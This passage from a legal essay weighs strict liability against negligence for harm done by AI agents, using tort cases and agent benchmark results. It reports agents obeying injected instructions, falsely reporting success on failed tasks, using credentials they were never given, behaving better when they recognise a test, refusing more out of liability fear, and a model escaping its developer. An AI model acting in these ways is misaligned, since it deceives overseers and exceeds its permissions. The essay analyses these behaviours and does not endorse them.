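Ramakrishnan wants to adapt this doctrine to AI models. If a model does something close to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, he thinks the victim's case should reach the jury without other evidence of carelessness. In the weaker version of his proposal, the jury may infer negligence from the malfunction. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it shows that it was not negligent. He reasons that the developer must either have skipped a precaution that would have revealed the model's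 tendency to behave this way, or have known about the tendency and released the model anyway.

He raises the objection that victims who can win without investigating will investigate less, so lawsuits will expose fewer dangerous practices. He answers that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He also points out that people now suing over harm from chatbots have made specific allegations of carelessness, as one would expect when worse conduct can mean higher damages.

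A jury can infer fault from a malfunction more safely when less risk remains after reasonable care. Suppose half of all agents come from careless developers, and these agents malfunction in 10% of some class of tasks. If careful developers' agents malfunction in 1%, about 91% of malfunctions come from careless developers' agents. If careful developers' agents malfunction in 8%, that share falls to 56%, only slightly more than half. Ramakrishnan's presumption therefore works best where reasonable care leaves little risk. Where much risk remains, juries applying it will often blame careful developers, and strict liability has the advantage of not requiring a finding of fault.

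Unlike the truck, AI agents rarely destroy the evidence, because a log of their actions usually survives. But that log doesn't show how well the developer tested the model, so Ramakrishnan's proposal addresses a gap that better logging by operators would not fill.

### Care that rises with the danger

Australia's highest court dealt with dangerous activities by demanding more care. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), a contractor's welding started a fire in a cold store, and a tenant lost a large stock of frozen vegetables. The court absorbed the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* into negligence and held that the care required rises with the danger. For the most dangerous work, it may come close to a guarantee of safety. An owner who has such work done can't escape the duty by hiring a contractor, so the port authority had to pay for the tenant's loss.

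American negligence law has a similar sliding standard, as Moran noted in the tank-car case. A Washington appeals court relied on it in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), also reprinted in Open Casebook. A friend's ram knocked down Jay Rhodes, who was 82, and butted him for up to half an hour, breaking five ribs, his sternum and his shoulder. Rhodes would not accuse his friend of carelessness and instead asked the court to make all ram owners strictly liable. The court refused, partly because the law already expects owners to take greater precautions with a ram than with a ewe, and Rhodes recovered nothing. Under this standard, the victim bears any harm that occurs despite the required care, however much care the law requires.

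For AI agents, a sliding standard would mean stronger checks on a bank transfer than on a calendar entry. The operator could build these checks around the agent, or the agent itself might become more cautious as the stakes rise, which can be tested.

### What tests of agents measure

Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps. They ran each task in a clean version and again with added problems. These included messages from someone other than the user asking the agent to change the task, instructions in records to do something unrelated, requests for changes in an app that the task didn't involve, and errors that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. On average, the agents completed 69.5% of the clean tasks, but only 31.3% when each task had every kind of problem that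 could apply to it. Claude Fable 5.1, the best performer on the clean tasks, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

Lia and Roy Dipta also graded the problems by what was at stake. The table gives the share of runs in which the agents made each mistake.

| Mistake | Reversible and stays with the user | Sends something away or deletes it | Moves money or exposes credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed another person's request to change the task | 45.9% | 34.0% | 44.8% |
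| Followed unrelated instructions in a record | 16.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Mishandled an action after an unclear error | 43.6% | 52.7% | 53.5% |

These agents followed requests to redirect a payment and requests to change a reminder at nearly the same rate, whereas a sensible employee would think harder about a colleague's request to redirect a payment. Whether the request came from a relative, a friend or a manager made little difference. After unclear errors, the agents did somewhat worse when money was involved. An operator therefore can't count on an agent to take more care when more is at stake, and has to supply that care through permissions and checks.

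These percentages don't yet measure residual risk. The researchers planted the problems, so the figures don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. The results also depended on where the researchers put them. Agents failed 3.6% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed when unrelated instructions came in an email, and 24.3% when the instructions came in a text message. The agents also had orders never to ask anyone for confirmation, which ruled out a common precaution.

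To estimate residual risk, an operator has to supply the missing numbers. Suppose one payment task in 1,000 meets a misleading request, the agent follows it 44.8% of the time, and each mistake costs an outsider $500. The expected harm is about 22 cents a task, or $2,240 a day for an operator whose agents handle 10,000 payment tasks daily. Suppose also that a reviewer spends ten seconds on each payment and catches nine mistakes in ten. The reviews take about 28 hours a day, which costs about $830 at $30 an hour, and they prevent $2,016 of harm. Under Judge Hand's formula, the operator would be negligent to skip the reviews. With them, the residual risk is $224 a day.

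### The limits of human approval

The least certain part of this estimate is that reviewers catch nine mistakes in ten. A reviewer can catch only what is visible in the request. If an agent asks to set a password that a friend has suggested, the user can see that it is the wrong one. If it asks to repeat a payment after an unclear error, the request looks the same as the original, and only someone who checks the account will find that the first payment went through. A reviewer who approves requests without reading them will catch neither mistake, and someone who has to judge 10,000 payments a day in ten seconds each has a strong incentive to stop reading. An operator can measure the catch rate by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many get through.

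Asking the agent afterwards how the task went is an even weaker check. When the only trouble was another person's request and the agent had read it, the agent followed the request and reported success in 53.1% of runs. It stopped and said it could not finish in only 1.7%. In failed runs that combined all the kinds of trouble, the models reported success 88% of the time on average, so a supervisor who relied on these reports would miss most of the failures.

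### Whose care, and at what date

The Third Restatement's test concerns the risk that remains when "all actors" take reasonable care, and several actors influence an agent's mistakes. The developer's choices matter a great deal. With all the trouble combined, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed the other person's request in 53.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 18.9%. The operator chooses the permissions and reviews. The companies that run the connected apps matter too. In about half of the runs in which an agent mishandled an unclear error, the app blocked the repeated action. In another 41.3%, the action took effect again, for example as a second payment.

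If a court assumes that all these companies are careful, it may find little remaining risk and refuse strict liability, as Posner did. The victim must then prove which company was careless. The switching line failed to do so when its case went back to the trial court. Ramakrishnan's presumption would make it easier to prove a developer careless, but his reasoning about skipped tests and knowing release doesn't directly apply to an operator that granted too many permissions.

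An operator sorting its agent's actions into tiers needs to estimate how much harm each action would still do, on average, after every precaution worth taking. For precautions that other companies control, it should assume the care they actually take rather than the care they ought to take. For example, if a payment service accepts duplicate payments, the operator has to plan for duplicates even if a better service would refuse them.

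The risk that remains after reasonable care can change when the model changes. In a hypothetical example, an operator's agent uses login details it was never given in 30% of test scenarios, and the developer's next model does so in 3%. If the newer model is better at recognising tests, it may behave better in them than in real work, so the real improvement may be smaller.

Illinois has applied strict liability to blasting since 1877, partly because the physical effects of dynamite have not changed. A tier based on an agent's failure rate can't last as long, and the operator should review it whenever the model changes. A safer model also raises the standard of care. Suppose the operator in the example kept using the older model for work in which misused login details could hurt outsiders. If the newer model did the same work at a similar price and its lower failure rate held up in practice,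 most of the harm from the older model would result from failing to take an available precaution rather than from residual risk. The operator would be liable for that harm under ordinary negligence.

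## Common usage, place and shared risk

Driving stays dangerous to people outside the car even when everyone takes reasonable care. In 2015, vehicle accidents killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in the United States. Yet an injured pedestrian has to prove that the driver was careless, because driving is common. Under the Third Restatement, an activity "of common usage" can't count as abnormally dangerous, however much harm it does.

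### What counts as common

Under the Restatement's commentary, which Shavell examines in his 2018 paper, an activity is common if "a large fraction of the people in the community" do it. An activity that only one company carries on can also be common if it is "pervasive", as supplying gas through pipes all over town may be. Courts have found it common to run a dam, irrigate crops, store petroleum and set off fireworks, but they have disagreed about spraying pesticides.

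Shavell found no other country with this requirement. In France and Germany, drivers usually have to pay the pedestrians and cyclists they injure, even if they drove carefully. In an English case about a tannery that polluted a city's water, the judges said that storing chemicals did not become a "natural" use of land just because tanners commonly did it. The tannery escaped liability only because it could not have foreseen the pollution. But other English judges have taken "natural" to mean ordinary for the place.

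One reason for the American rule is that people learn to protect themselves from common dangers. Passers-by keep away from a hedge trimmer, while a tenant may not know that a neighbour keeps a poisonous snake. Shavell replies that if people's caution makes a common activity safe, the activity already fails the Restatement's first requirement, that a serious risk remain after reasonable care. Common usage therefore matters only when an activity is still dangerous. A better reason for the rule is that people who all do the same thing expose each other to the same danger.

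### Fletcher's argument from shared risk

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, turned this idea into a general theory of who should pay for accidents. His argument has four steps:

1. People have a right to roughly the same degree of security from one another.
2. When two people expose each other to similar risks, neither has less security than the other. Each gives up some safety in order to do the activity.
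3. When one person exposes another to a much greater risk than he faces in return, the other person has less than an equal share of security.
4. Compensation makes up for the missing share.

It follows that people should receive compensation for harm from one-sided risks but not for harm from risks they share. The usefulness of the activity doesn't matter. A defendant can still be excused, for example if he could not have known of the danger.

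Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so after a collision each side must prove that the other was careless. A homeowner poses no danger to the planes overhead, so Fletcher would make the owner of a plane pay if it fell on a house. He also imagines the reservoir from *Rylands v Fletcher* in "textile country", among many mills and dams. There each owner could flood the others, so strict liability would only replace the risk of a flood with the risk of having to pay for one.

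He explains negligence in the same way. Drivers accept the ordinary dangers of traffic from one another, and a careless driver adds more danger than that. Common usage is a rough sign of shared risk. If few people do something dangerous, their neighbours probably don't expose them to anything similar.

Common usage can mislead as a sign of shared risk, as it did in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*, a 1987 case from Washington State. A plane with a newly converted engine crash-landed on Douglas Crosby's property. Justice Callow held for the majority that Crosby had to prove negligence. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the court relied partly on how common aviation had become. It also thought it inconsistent to excuse people on the ground from proving negligence when passengers had to prove it. Under Fletcher's theory, the different treatment is justified because passengers have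 joined in the flight and homeowners have not. A dissenting judge likewise stressed that the victim was "wholly innocent".

The table compares the two approaches. The last column includes some cases that Fletcher did not discuss.

| Accident | Rule if common usage decides | Rule if shared risk decides |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful drivers collide | Negligence | Negligence |
| A careful driver hits someone who never drives | Negligence | Strict liability |
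| A plane falls on a house | Negligence, in Washington State | Strict liability |
| A gas main explodes under a street | Negligence | Strict liability |
| Blasting cracks a neighbour's wall | Strict liability | Strict liability |

Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that the theory in Fletcher's paper fails. If the wrong lies in taking away someone's equal security, a neighbour commits it by bringing home an ocelot, before the animal attacks anyone. The neighbour should therefore pay for the risk even if nobody is ever hurt, but tort law compensates only harm.

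Her driving examples are more damaging to Fletcher's theory. If most drivers on a motorway speed or talk on their phones, they endanger each other equally, so on his theory none of them is negligent. Under Judge Hand's formula, they would still be negligent, because putting down a phone is a small burden and prevents serious accidents. Shared risk may be a good reason not to compensate people for the harm that remains after reasonable care, but it can't determine how much care is reasonable.

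### Shavell's case against the requirement

Shavell wants courts to drop common usage and ask only whether the activity is dangerous. His main argument starts with a single blasting firm that would train its workers better under strict liability, because the training costs less than the harm it prevents. The number of other firms that blast doesn't affect this comparison, so if strict liability is worthwhile for one firm, it must be worthwhile for each of a thousand.

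He also states the point formally. Let total welfare be

W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

where each term depends only on one actor, the people that actor might hurt and the liability rule for that actor. If strict liability raises one term, it raises the total, whatever happens to the other terms.

The common-usage requirement also exempts the activities that do the most damage overall from strict liability. Shavell argues that if keeping a poisonous snake is as dangerous to neighbours as driving is to cyclists, the country would do better to exempt the few snake owners than the millions of drivers. Hunting, construction and gas transmission are exempt for the same reason as driving. A hunter who saw hikers nearby in the morning might still shoot at a distant deer later that day. A court is unlikely to learn that he saw them, so negligence law gives him little reason not to shoot.

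Fletcher's theory doesn't justify the requirement, because a householder poses no comparable danger to a railway or a gas company. Shavell also rejects the theory where risks are shared. In his example, farmers burn their fields and sometimes set fire to each other's land, at an average cost of $500 a year to each. A precaution costing each farmer $100 a year would prevent all of these fires, but courts can't tell who has taken it. Farmers therefore skip the precaution under negligence but take it under strict liability, which leaves each of them $400 a year better off.

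Fletcher could reply that the example depends on poor evidence. If a log or a neighbour could show who had taken the precaution, a negligence rule would produce the same result. He could also reply that he was describing what people owe each other, not what makes them richer, but that reply is weaker because it is hard to see who suffers an injustice under a rule that benefits every farmer.

In his formal argument, Shavell also assumes that the harm one actor does is independent of how many others do the same thing. This is roughly true of blasting but not of traffic, where the danger from one car depends on the other cars. He leaves collisions between drivers out of his proposal, partly because both sides often suffer harm. AI agents that trade with each other are closer to cars in this respect, but his argument applies fully to an agent that deletes a stranger's listing, which is closer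 to a blaster.

### Handing care over to a machine

Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, offers a different account of what is wrong with dangerous activities. In her view, tort law requires people to notice those around them, understand their situation and change course to avoid hurting them, and a person who does this badly is negligent. Strict liability is the remedy for a separate wrong, which a person commits by handing the whole task to something that can't do it, even if the decision was reasonable and accidents are rare.

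Her standard example is dynamite. It saves a demolition crew a lot of work, but its blast can't detect a passer-by or slow down. Courts treated early cars differently because a driver remained in control. A Georgia court held in 1907 that people should fear "the ferocity of those who drive them", not the cars themselves.

Tilley applies the same distinction to AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Tilley would apply negligence to this crash because Uber had put a person in the car to supervise it. She would apply strict liability if the car had been fully autonomous. She would also apply negligence to the Detroit police, who arrested the wrong man after a face-recognition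 program matched his photograph, because officers decided what to do with the match. In each case she holds the user of the system responsible, not its maker. For an AI agent, the user would be the operator.

An AI agent is a harder case than dynamite because it can follow instructions about how to treat other people. Suppose a company's agent sends reminders about unpaid bills and passes overdue accounts to a debt collector. The company tells it to stop and alert an employee if a customer disputes the bill or mentions a death in the family. When a customer replies that her husband died last week, the agent reads the message and stops.

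Tilley wrote in 2022 that AI systems would always struggle to understand context as people do. Current agents can often do what this company asks, though not reliably, and in Lia and Roy Dipta's tests they were hardly more careful when money was at stake. If the wrong lies in using something that can't respond to people, that wrong is now a matter of degree, and an operator would have to measure it for each task.

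But Tilley's theory doesn't depend on failure rates. She would keep strict liability even for self-driving cars that were safer than human drivers, because the owner would still have given up the chance to care for others in person. Under her theory, the company's instruction makes no difference, since nobody at the company was paying attention to the widow. Her position is consistent but very broad. It would put an agent that sends dentists' appointment reminders in the same strict liability class as dynamite, so it doesn't help an operator decide which actions to restrict.

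Applying negligence instead of strict liability when a human is in control also gives the operator a reason to keep a person involved in name only. A company could employ someone to approve thousands of payments a day at ten seconds each. Tilley recognises that people rely too much on machines and expects courts to treat this as carelessness more often, but the victim would still have to prove carelessness. A rule based on human control should therefore depend on how many mistakes the reviewer catches.

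Tilley keeps common usage as a limit on strict liability. If a community has accepted a technology along with its dangers, she thinks using it no longer wrongs anyone. She answers Shavell about cars the same way, arguing that voters can elect lawmakers to restrict driving and that judges should not do it for them. But she warns that widespread use may not show acceptance. Pedestrians can't choose streets without self-driving cars, and people in the news can't choose to have only human reporters write about them.

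### When everyone's agent does it

Ramakrishnan expects common usage to make strict liability for AI harder to justify over time, because more developers, including some outside the United States, are becoming able to build models with highly dangerous capabilities. He quotes an Anthropic co-founder who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which was highly capable at hacking, was "not a special model" and predicted that Chinese open-source models would have the same abilities within a year and a half. Each such release makes it harder to call the activity uncommon, but the capability remains just as dangerous.

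The same thing could happen to everyday actions. Each run of the shoe company's agent causes an expected $4 of harm to honest sellers, and under strict liability the company stops after three runs a day. If 50 brands do the same and their harms add up, the sellers lose $600 a day. If a court then decides that these sweeps are common and applies the more lenient rule of negligence, each brand goes back to five runs and the sellers' losses rise to $1,000 a day.

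An operator that sorts actions into tiers should therefore ignore how many other companies' agents perform them. It can instead ask, as Fletcher does, whether the people an action might hurt could do the same kind of harm to the operator. Two wholesalers whose agents place orders with each other run similar risks, so they might reasonably agree to bear their own losses from honest mistakes. Like Hurd's drivers, they would still owe each other reasonable precautions. An individual seller, by contrast, has no agent that could take down the shoe company's listings. The answer can differ for the same action, depending on whom it might hurt.

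Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* that tort law should pay more attention to how fairly people share the benefits and burdens of risky activities. This matters for agents because adoption may spread the risks much more widely than the gains. If every brand on a marketplace uses takedown agents, all the brands benefit, but the sellers may only see more mistaken removals.

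### Pile driving at the Inner Harbor

Under the Second Restatement, courts also consider whether the activity suits its location. Judge Rubin (2008), in *Michela Gallagher v. H.V. Pierhomes, LLC et al*, gave this factor great weight in a Maryland appeal. Two companies were building 58 townhouses on piers at a former shipyard in Baltimore's Inner Harbor. Between September 2003 and October 2004 they drove piles into the harbour bed to support the piers. Gallagher lived 325 feet away in a house built shortly before the War of 1812. She felt the vibrations, and cracks appeared in her plaster walls.

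Gallagher dropped her negligence claim and relied on strict liability and nuisance. The jury found that the pile driving had damaged her house and awarded her $55,189.14. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the appeals court agreed.

The common usage factor favoured Gallagher, because the average citizen does not drive piles. Nearly all the other factors went against her. The court considered the damage relatively minor, because the house was still sound and habitable. Engineers had set limits on the vibrations and monitored them with two permanent stations and five mobile sensors. Above all, the court could think of no more suitable place for pile driving. Nearly every structure at the Inner Harbor stands on piles, and the Army Corps of Engineers would not allow the builders to fill in the water instead.

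In an earlier Maryland case, *Yommer v. McKenzie* (1969), a petrol station's tank leaked into a neighbouring family's well. The state's highest court held the station's owners liable without proof of negligence. It accepted that petrol stations are not usually dangerous but found that a large tank beside a family's only source of water was in the wrong place.

Courts in Connecticut, Minnesota and Washington have treated pile driving much like blasting and imposed strict liability for the vibrations. An Illinois court refused to do so in a case where a contractor driving piles in the Chicago River had allegedly damaged an old tunnel. In April 1992, river water flooded downtown buildings through the tunnel, and about 200,000 people had to leave. The court still held that a river was an appropriate place to drive piles.

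The Baltimore ruling is weakest on the question of care. Vibrations near Gallagher's house never exceeded a tenth of the engineers' limit, yet the jury found that they had cracked her walls. If the jury was right, the monitoring showed only that the builders had kept to a limit that did not protect a house of that age. The court's view of place is also incomplete, because it explained why the builders had to drive piles in the harbour but not why a neighbour whose house stood on solid earth should pay for the damage. Gallagher would have a good claim under Fletcher's theory, since she exposed the builders to no similar risk.

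### Test copies and live systems

For an AI agent, the counterpart of place is the environment where its action takes effect. Suppose an agent deletes 10,000 old customer records. In a test copy, an engineer can restore them in minutes and nobody outside the company notices. In the company's live system, the deletion may disrupt its own business. If the company looks after the records for a medical clinic, patients may miss treatment. Who the same command could harm depends on the environment, so an operator needs to know whether the system is live and whose data it holds.

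The Baltimore court treated a place as suitable partly because the work could not be done anywhere else. Many agent actions also have to be done in the live system. An agent cannot pay a real invoice in a test copy, for example. This is a good reason to allow the payment but not to put it in a lower tier, because a stranger whose money goes to the wrong account loses just as much.

Environment is a more useful criterion for software than place is for building work, because an operator can often change it easily. Builders can't test their piles on a copy of the city, but an operator can have its agent run a deletion on a copy of the system, compare the result with what it expected, and only then give the agent access to the live system.

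A system labelled a test copy can still be unsafe. A copy of a shop's order system may contain real customers' addresses, and an agent working in it could send them real emails. Ramakrishnan mentions the first known case of a misaligned model that escaped from the AI company using it internally and caused trouble outside. Before putting an action in a lower tier because it happens in a test environment, an operator should check what that environment connects to and whether the agent can get out.

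## The value of the activity

Under factor (f), the last of six in the Second Restatement, a court weighs an activity's dangers against its "value to the community", so a useful enough business may escape strict liability for harm it causes despite reasonable care. Companies that build or use AI agents would welcome such a rule because they can point to large benefits. But it isn't obvious why a benefit to one person should excuse harm to another, and lawyers have argued about factor (f) since the 1960s.

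### How value got on to the list

The official comment on factor (f), part of which appears in the Supreme Court of Alaska's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), is mainly about towns that depend on a dangerous industry. If a town depends on making cement, a court may treat the cement plant as a normal activity there, despite the dust. In Texas and Oklahoma, a properly run oil or gas well in the country doesn't count as abnormally dangerous, though courts in Kansas and Indiana have decided otherwise. The factor has some basis in fairness when many of the people who breathe the cement dust also earn their living from the plant, but much less when the benefit goes to somebody else.

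Members of the American Law Institute tried to remove the factor in 1964, in a debate that Boston recounts. Professor Fleming feared that it would become "the lever for destroying the whole purpose" of strict liability. The Institute's vice-president pointed out that the judges in *Rylands v Fletcher* had ignored the reservoir's value. William Prosser, who had drafted the list, said he would be happy to drop factor (f) but couldn't square that with the cases. Courts had exempted coal mines in Pennsylvania and oil wells in Texas from strict liability because they were so important there. The motion to delete the factor failed on a voice vote.

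Page Keeton, who had proposed the motion, repeated his objection twenty years later when he revised Prosser's textbook. He argued that if an activity isn't worth its risks, it is negligent to do it at all. The activities left for strict liability are therefore useful ones, and if usefulness were an excuse, it would excuse nearly all of them. Francis Bohlen had gone further in 1911, when he thought a large public benefit was all the more reason for the public to compensate the victim through the defendant. Another leading textbook shares Keeton's view but concedes that, because the law uses both fault and strict liability, a test for choosing between them may need factors that would be irrelevant under either principle alone.

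In the decisions Boston surveyed, factor (f) hardly ever decided the outcome, and judges usually asserted an activity's value without evidence. In one Kansas case, landowners sought the cost of cleaning up solvents that a company had used to degrease metal parts for small planes. The federal court counted the value of the whole aviation industry in the company's favour, because the industry employed tens of thousands of people in Wichita. Since nobody had proposed closing the industry, the court could have asked instead what Wichita would lose if the company paid for the clean-up.

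An older ruling relied more openly on the value of the activity. In *Rose v. Socony-Vacuum* (1934), an oil refinery in Rhode Island polluted the water under a neighbouring farm, and the farmer lost 136 hogs and 700 hens. The state's highest court rejected his claim, partly because the refinery made "one of the prime necessities of modern life". But the refinery could presumably have compensated him and kept operating.

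### The storehouse outside Anchorage

On 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storehouse north of Anchorage. The blast damaged buildings two miles away and registered at an earthquake station about 30 miles away. Four young men had set it off, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the site a day or two earlier.

Du Pont leased the storehouse and Yukon Equipment ran it. The companies argued that the community needed a supply of explosives within reach. They also pointed out that the federal government had set the land aside for storing explosives, and that the nearest building used for anything else was 3,820 feet away. They wanted the court to weigh all six factors before holding them strictly liable.

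The Supreme Court of Alaska thought the companies would probably lose even under the six factors, but it refused to apply them to explosives. The judges thought that weighing risk against place and precautions was too much like a negligence test, and more than a century of decisions had already settled who pays for explosions. They saw no reason to treat a homesteader in a remote corner of the state differently from a city resident whose house is destroyed. Either loss is "a cost of the business of storing or using explosives". Companies would still have an incentive to choose safe sites, since they would pay less for an explosion in an empty place.

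The thieves' involvement didn't change the result. The companies knew that people had broken into their storehouses at least six times before. The court held that destroying a building to hide a theft is not so extraordinary an act that the building's owner should escape liability.

One judge agreed that the companies should pay but would have reached that result by weighing the six factors. His approach may be more relevant to AI agents. The majority skipped the weighing because explosives had such a long legal history, but it accepted that a court might need all six factors for a hazard without such a history.

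### What strict liability already counts

The English Court of Appeal answered the argument from value more bluntly in *Powell v Fall* (1880). Sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road had set fire to a haystack, although the crew had taken reasonable care. The court upheld the ruling that the owner had to pay. Lord Justice Bramwell reasoned that the owner of a profitable machine can afford to pay for the damage it does, and that a machine whose earnings won't cover the damage "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

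On this view, the owner weighs the value of an activity under strict liability when deciding whether to carry on. The shoe company, for example, still does its three best runs and pays for the harm. Shavell gives the same answer to the worry that strict liability will discourage useful business. If a firm cuts back once it has to pay for the harm, the part it gave up was worth less than it cost, including the harm.

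Judge Posner has suggested another link between value and liability. He presumes that common activities are highly valuable, so strict liability would hardly reduce them, while rare ones are probably less valuable and easier to discourage. Shavell finds no basis for this. Someone who keeps a poisonous snake may enjoy it as much as someone else enjoys a poodle, and a person who would never give up driving may still give up the least useful trips. Similarly, agents may be worth billions to business as a whole, but the shoe company's fourth run of the day may still not be worth doing.

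But Bramwell's test counts only what the owner earns. Suppose the traction engine had also cleared a whole village's road of snow for free. The owner might have given up the engine to avoid paying for burnt haystacks, even if the villagers would rather have kept it and put up with an occasional fire. This gain to people who don't pay is an external benefit, and neither the owner's accounts nor strict liability includes it.

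### The five runs again

Suppose each run of the shoe company's agent also saves shoppers $4 that they would have spent on worthless fakes. The fifth run is worth $2 to the company and $4 to the shoppers. It costs $1 in checks and does $4 of harm to honest sellers, so it leaves society $1 better off. All five runs are now worth doing, for a net gain of $28. The company does all five under negligence, but under strict liability it still stops after three, and the gain is only $24.

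The result depends on the size of the external benefit:

| External benefit per run | Best number of runs | Largest possible net gain | Net gain under negligence (5 runs) | Net gain under strict liability (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3 | $12 | $8 | $12 |
| $1 | 3 or 4 | $15 | $13 | $15 |
| $2 | 4 | $19 | $18 | $18 |
| $3 | 4 or 5 | $23 | $23 | $21 |
| $4 | 5 | $28 | $28 | $24 |

In Shavell's notation, with e for the external benefit of one run, the company should stop when another run would be worth less to it than

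x* + p(x*)h − e

Under strict liability it leaves out e, and under negligence it leaves out both e and the remaining harm, p(x*)h. Negligence therefore gives exactly the right number when e equals p(x*)h.

Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on how far people expose each other to similar risks and on how much of an activity's benefit and risk falls on outsiders. In *Duty in Tort Law* (2006), he argues that strict liability is best when an activity's external costs far exceed its external benefits, and that negligence is best when the two are roughly equal. When the external benefits are much larger, he would sometimes remove even the duty to take care, which subsidizes the activity by saving people the cost of precautions.

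Hylton's main example is a lion. Keeping one in a back garden endangers the neighbours and gives them little in return, so the owner is strictly liable even if the cage is impenetrable. Some courts apply negligence to zoos, which Hylton explains by the substantial benefits zoos bring the public. He thinks Posner and Shavell can't explain the difference. He says their reasoning would put nearly everything, including driving, under strict liability, because some risk always remains after reasonable care.

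The zoo is a doubtful example of external benefit, though, because most people who enjoy a zoo buy a ticket. The Third Restatement's distinction between injured neighbours and injured visitors is easier to apply, because a court doesn't have to estimate what a zoo is worth to a city.

Freeing people from the duty of care is also a wasteful subsidy. If the shoe company could skip its $1 check, it would save $1 per run, but the sellers would lose another $6.

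*The Domain of Torts* (Stein, 2017) also puts benefits at the centre of tort law, but focuses on whether the injurer sought a private or a public benefit. The shoe company seeks only its own profit, but its agent may benefit shoppers greatly, so the amount of benefit to others seems the better guide to how many times the agent should run.

With an external benefit of $4, a negligence rule produces the right number of runs, but the honest sellers still lose $20 a day so that shoppers can save $20. Fletcher would say that the sellers are owed compensation however useful the sweeps are.

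### Paying for the benefit separately

Shavell's solution, strict liability combined with a subsidy, gives the sellers their money and still gives society its five runs. In his example, a blasting job does $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefit, perhaps because the firm hires people who would otherwise be out of work. The firm should therefore pay $4,000. Under strict liability it pays $5,000, and under negligence a careful firm pays nothing. If the government makes the firm strictly liable and also gives it $1,000 a job, the firm pays a net $4,000. He admits in a note that without the subsidy, either rule may do better, depending on the size of the harm and the benefit.

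If the shoe company is strictly liable but receives a subsidy of $4 a run, each additional run costs it $1 again. The company does all five runs, the sellers receive full compensation, and taxpayers spend $20 a day. Gabriel Weil recommended the same approach for AI in a 2024 essay, using grants, tax credits and prizes to subsidize the kinds of development that benefit outsiders.

Ramakrishnan thinks this would fail for general-purpose AI models. He objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, when they can't charge for all the good. He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. Alaska's court made the explosives companies pay for what the thieves did, but Ramakrishnan doubts any court would make the developer pay for the beginner's theft. The same lessons help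 many honest people, and a developer that had to pay for every misuse would have reason to limit what its model teaches them.

Bramwell would reply that a business that can't pay for the damage it causes should close. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer has many choices short of closing. It might avoid ordinary consumers, some of whom have mental-health problems, and sell only to businesses, or it might keep a model on the market but train it to refuse more questions. He adds that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. Vaccines illustrate his point well because they can protect people who never receive them and therefore never pay.

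He raises two objections to the proposal for subsidies. First, the right subsidy would be hard to work out even for cars, and a general-purpose model has far more uses. Second, however large a general subsidy the developer receives, it still saves money each time its model refuses a risky request. To change that, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances. He doubts that a legislature would pass such a scheme or that officials could run it. Until one exists, he wants courts to keep to a negligence standard for activities with large external benefits.

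### A question about a painkiller

Ramakrishnan's main example is how freely a model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a widely available medicine. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pharmacy chain's customer advice agent uses the model to answer a million such questions a year. On average, each answer is worth $2 to customers and their families, mostly because it prevents accidental overdoses, and earns the developer 10 cents. Once a year, someone uses an answer to harm themselves, and the loss is $1 million.

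The answers do $2 million of good and $1 million of harm, so the agent should give them. A strictly liable developer would earn $100,000 and pay $1 million, so it would train the model to refuse. A general grant of $10 million wouldn't change that decision, because the developer would keep the grant either way and still save $900,000 by refusing. Only a subsidy of more than 90 cents for each answer about doses would work, and questions about allergies or chest pain would each need a different rate. Ramakrishnan is right on this point.

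Under negligence, the developer pays nothing if answering was reasonable, so the model can help. The developer still has to take care. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now look for signs of mental distress in conversations, and he would hold a developer accountable for neglecting a readily available safeguard of this kind. If the safeguard cost $200,000 a year and prevented half the harm, the developer would have to adopt it under Judge Hand's formula.

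But much of the $2 may not be an external benefit, because it goes to customers. If they knew what the answers were worth, the pharmacy could charge for them, or would lose business to a rival with a more helpful agent. The benefit escapes the developer only where people pay a flat fee or nothing, or never find out that an answer saved them from a mistake. The person harmed is also a customer, and Shavell's argument for strict liability is weaker for customers than for outsiders. Strict liability therefore does badly in the case Ramakrishnan chose partly because the argument for it was already weak there.

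He concedes that negligence could also make models too cautious, since juries make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive even for the winner. A jury would see one injured person and none of the million who got a useful answer. He suggests that judges might dismiss more of these claims early, sometimes by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care. This is close to Hylton's rule for activities with very large external benefits. Such rulings would also protect some careless developers.

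Now suppose a customer asks the same agent to send new dosing instructions to the care home where her father lives. If the agent gets them wrong, the person hurt is her father, who never asked it for anything. The agent could instead send the instructions to a pharmacist, who would check them within an hour. A strictly liable pharmacy would probably require this check in all but the most urgent cases. The check would delay the help to her father by up to an hour, but he would still receive it.

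### The value of one action

Both requests come under medical AI, so a court or an operator that asked how valuable medical AI is would treat them alike. Ramakrishnan warns against judging value "at too high a level of generality". He says that even someone who thinks fully autonomous agents do more harm than good could accept that models for diagnosing illness are worth having. Diagnosis is still too broad a category for an operator, which has to decide about one action, such as sending instructions to a care home without a check. The promise of AI in medicine is no more relevant to that decision than Wichita's aviation jobs were to the solvents.

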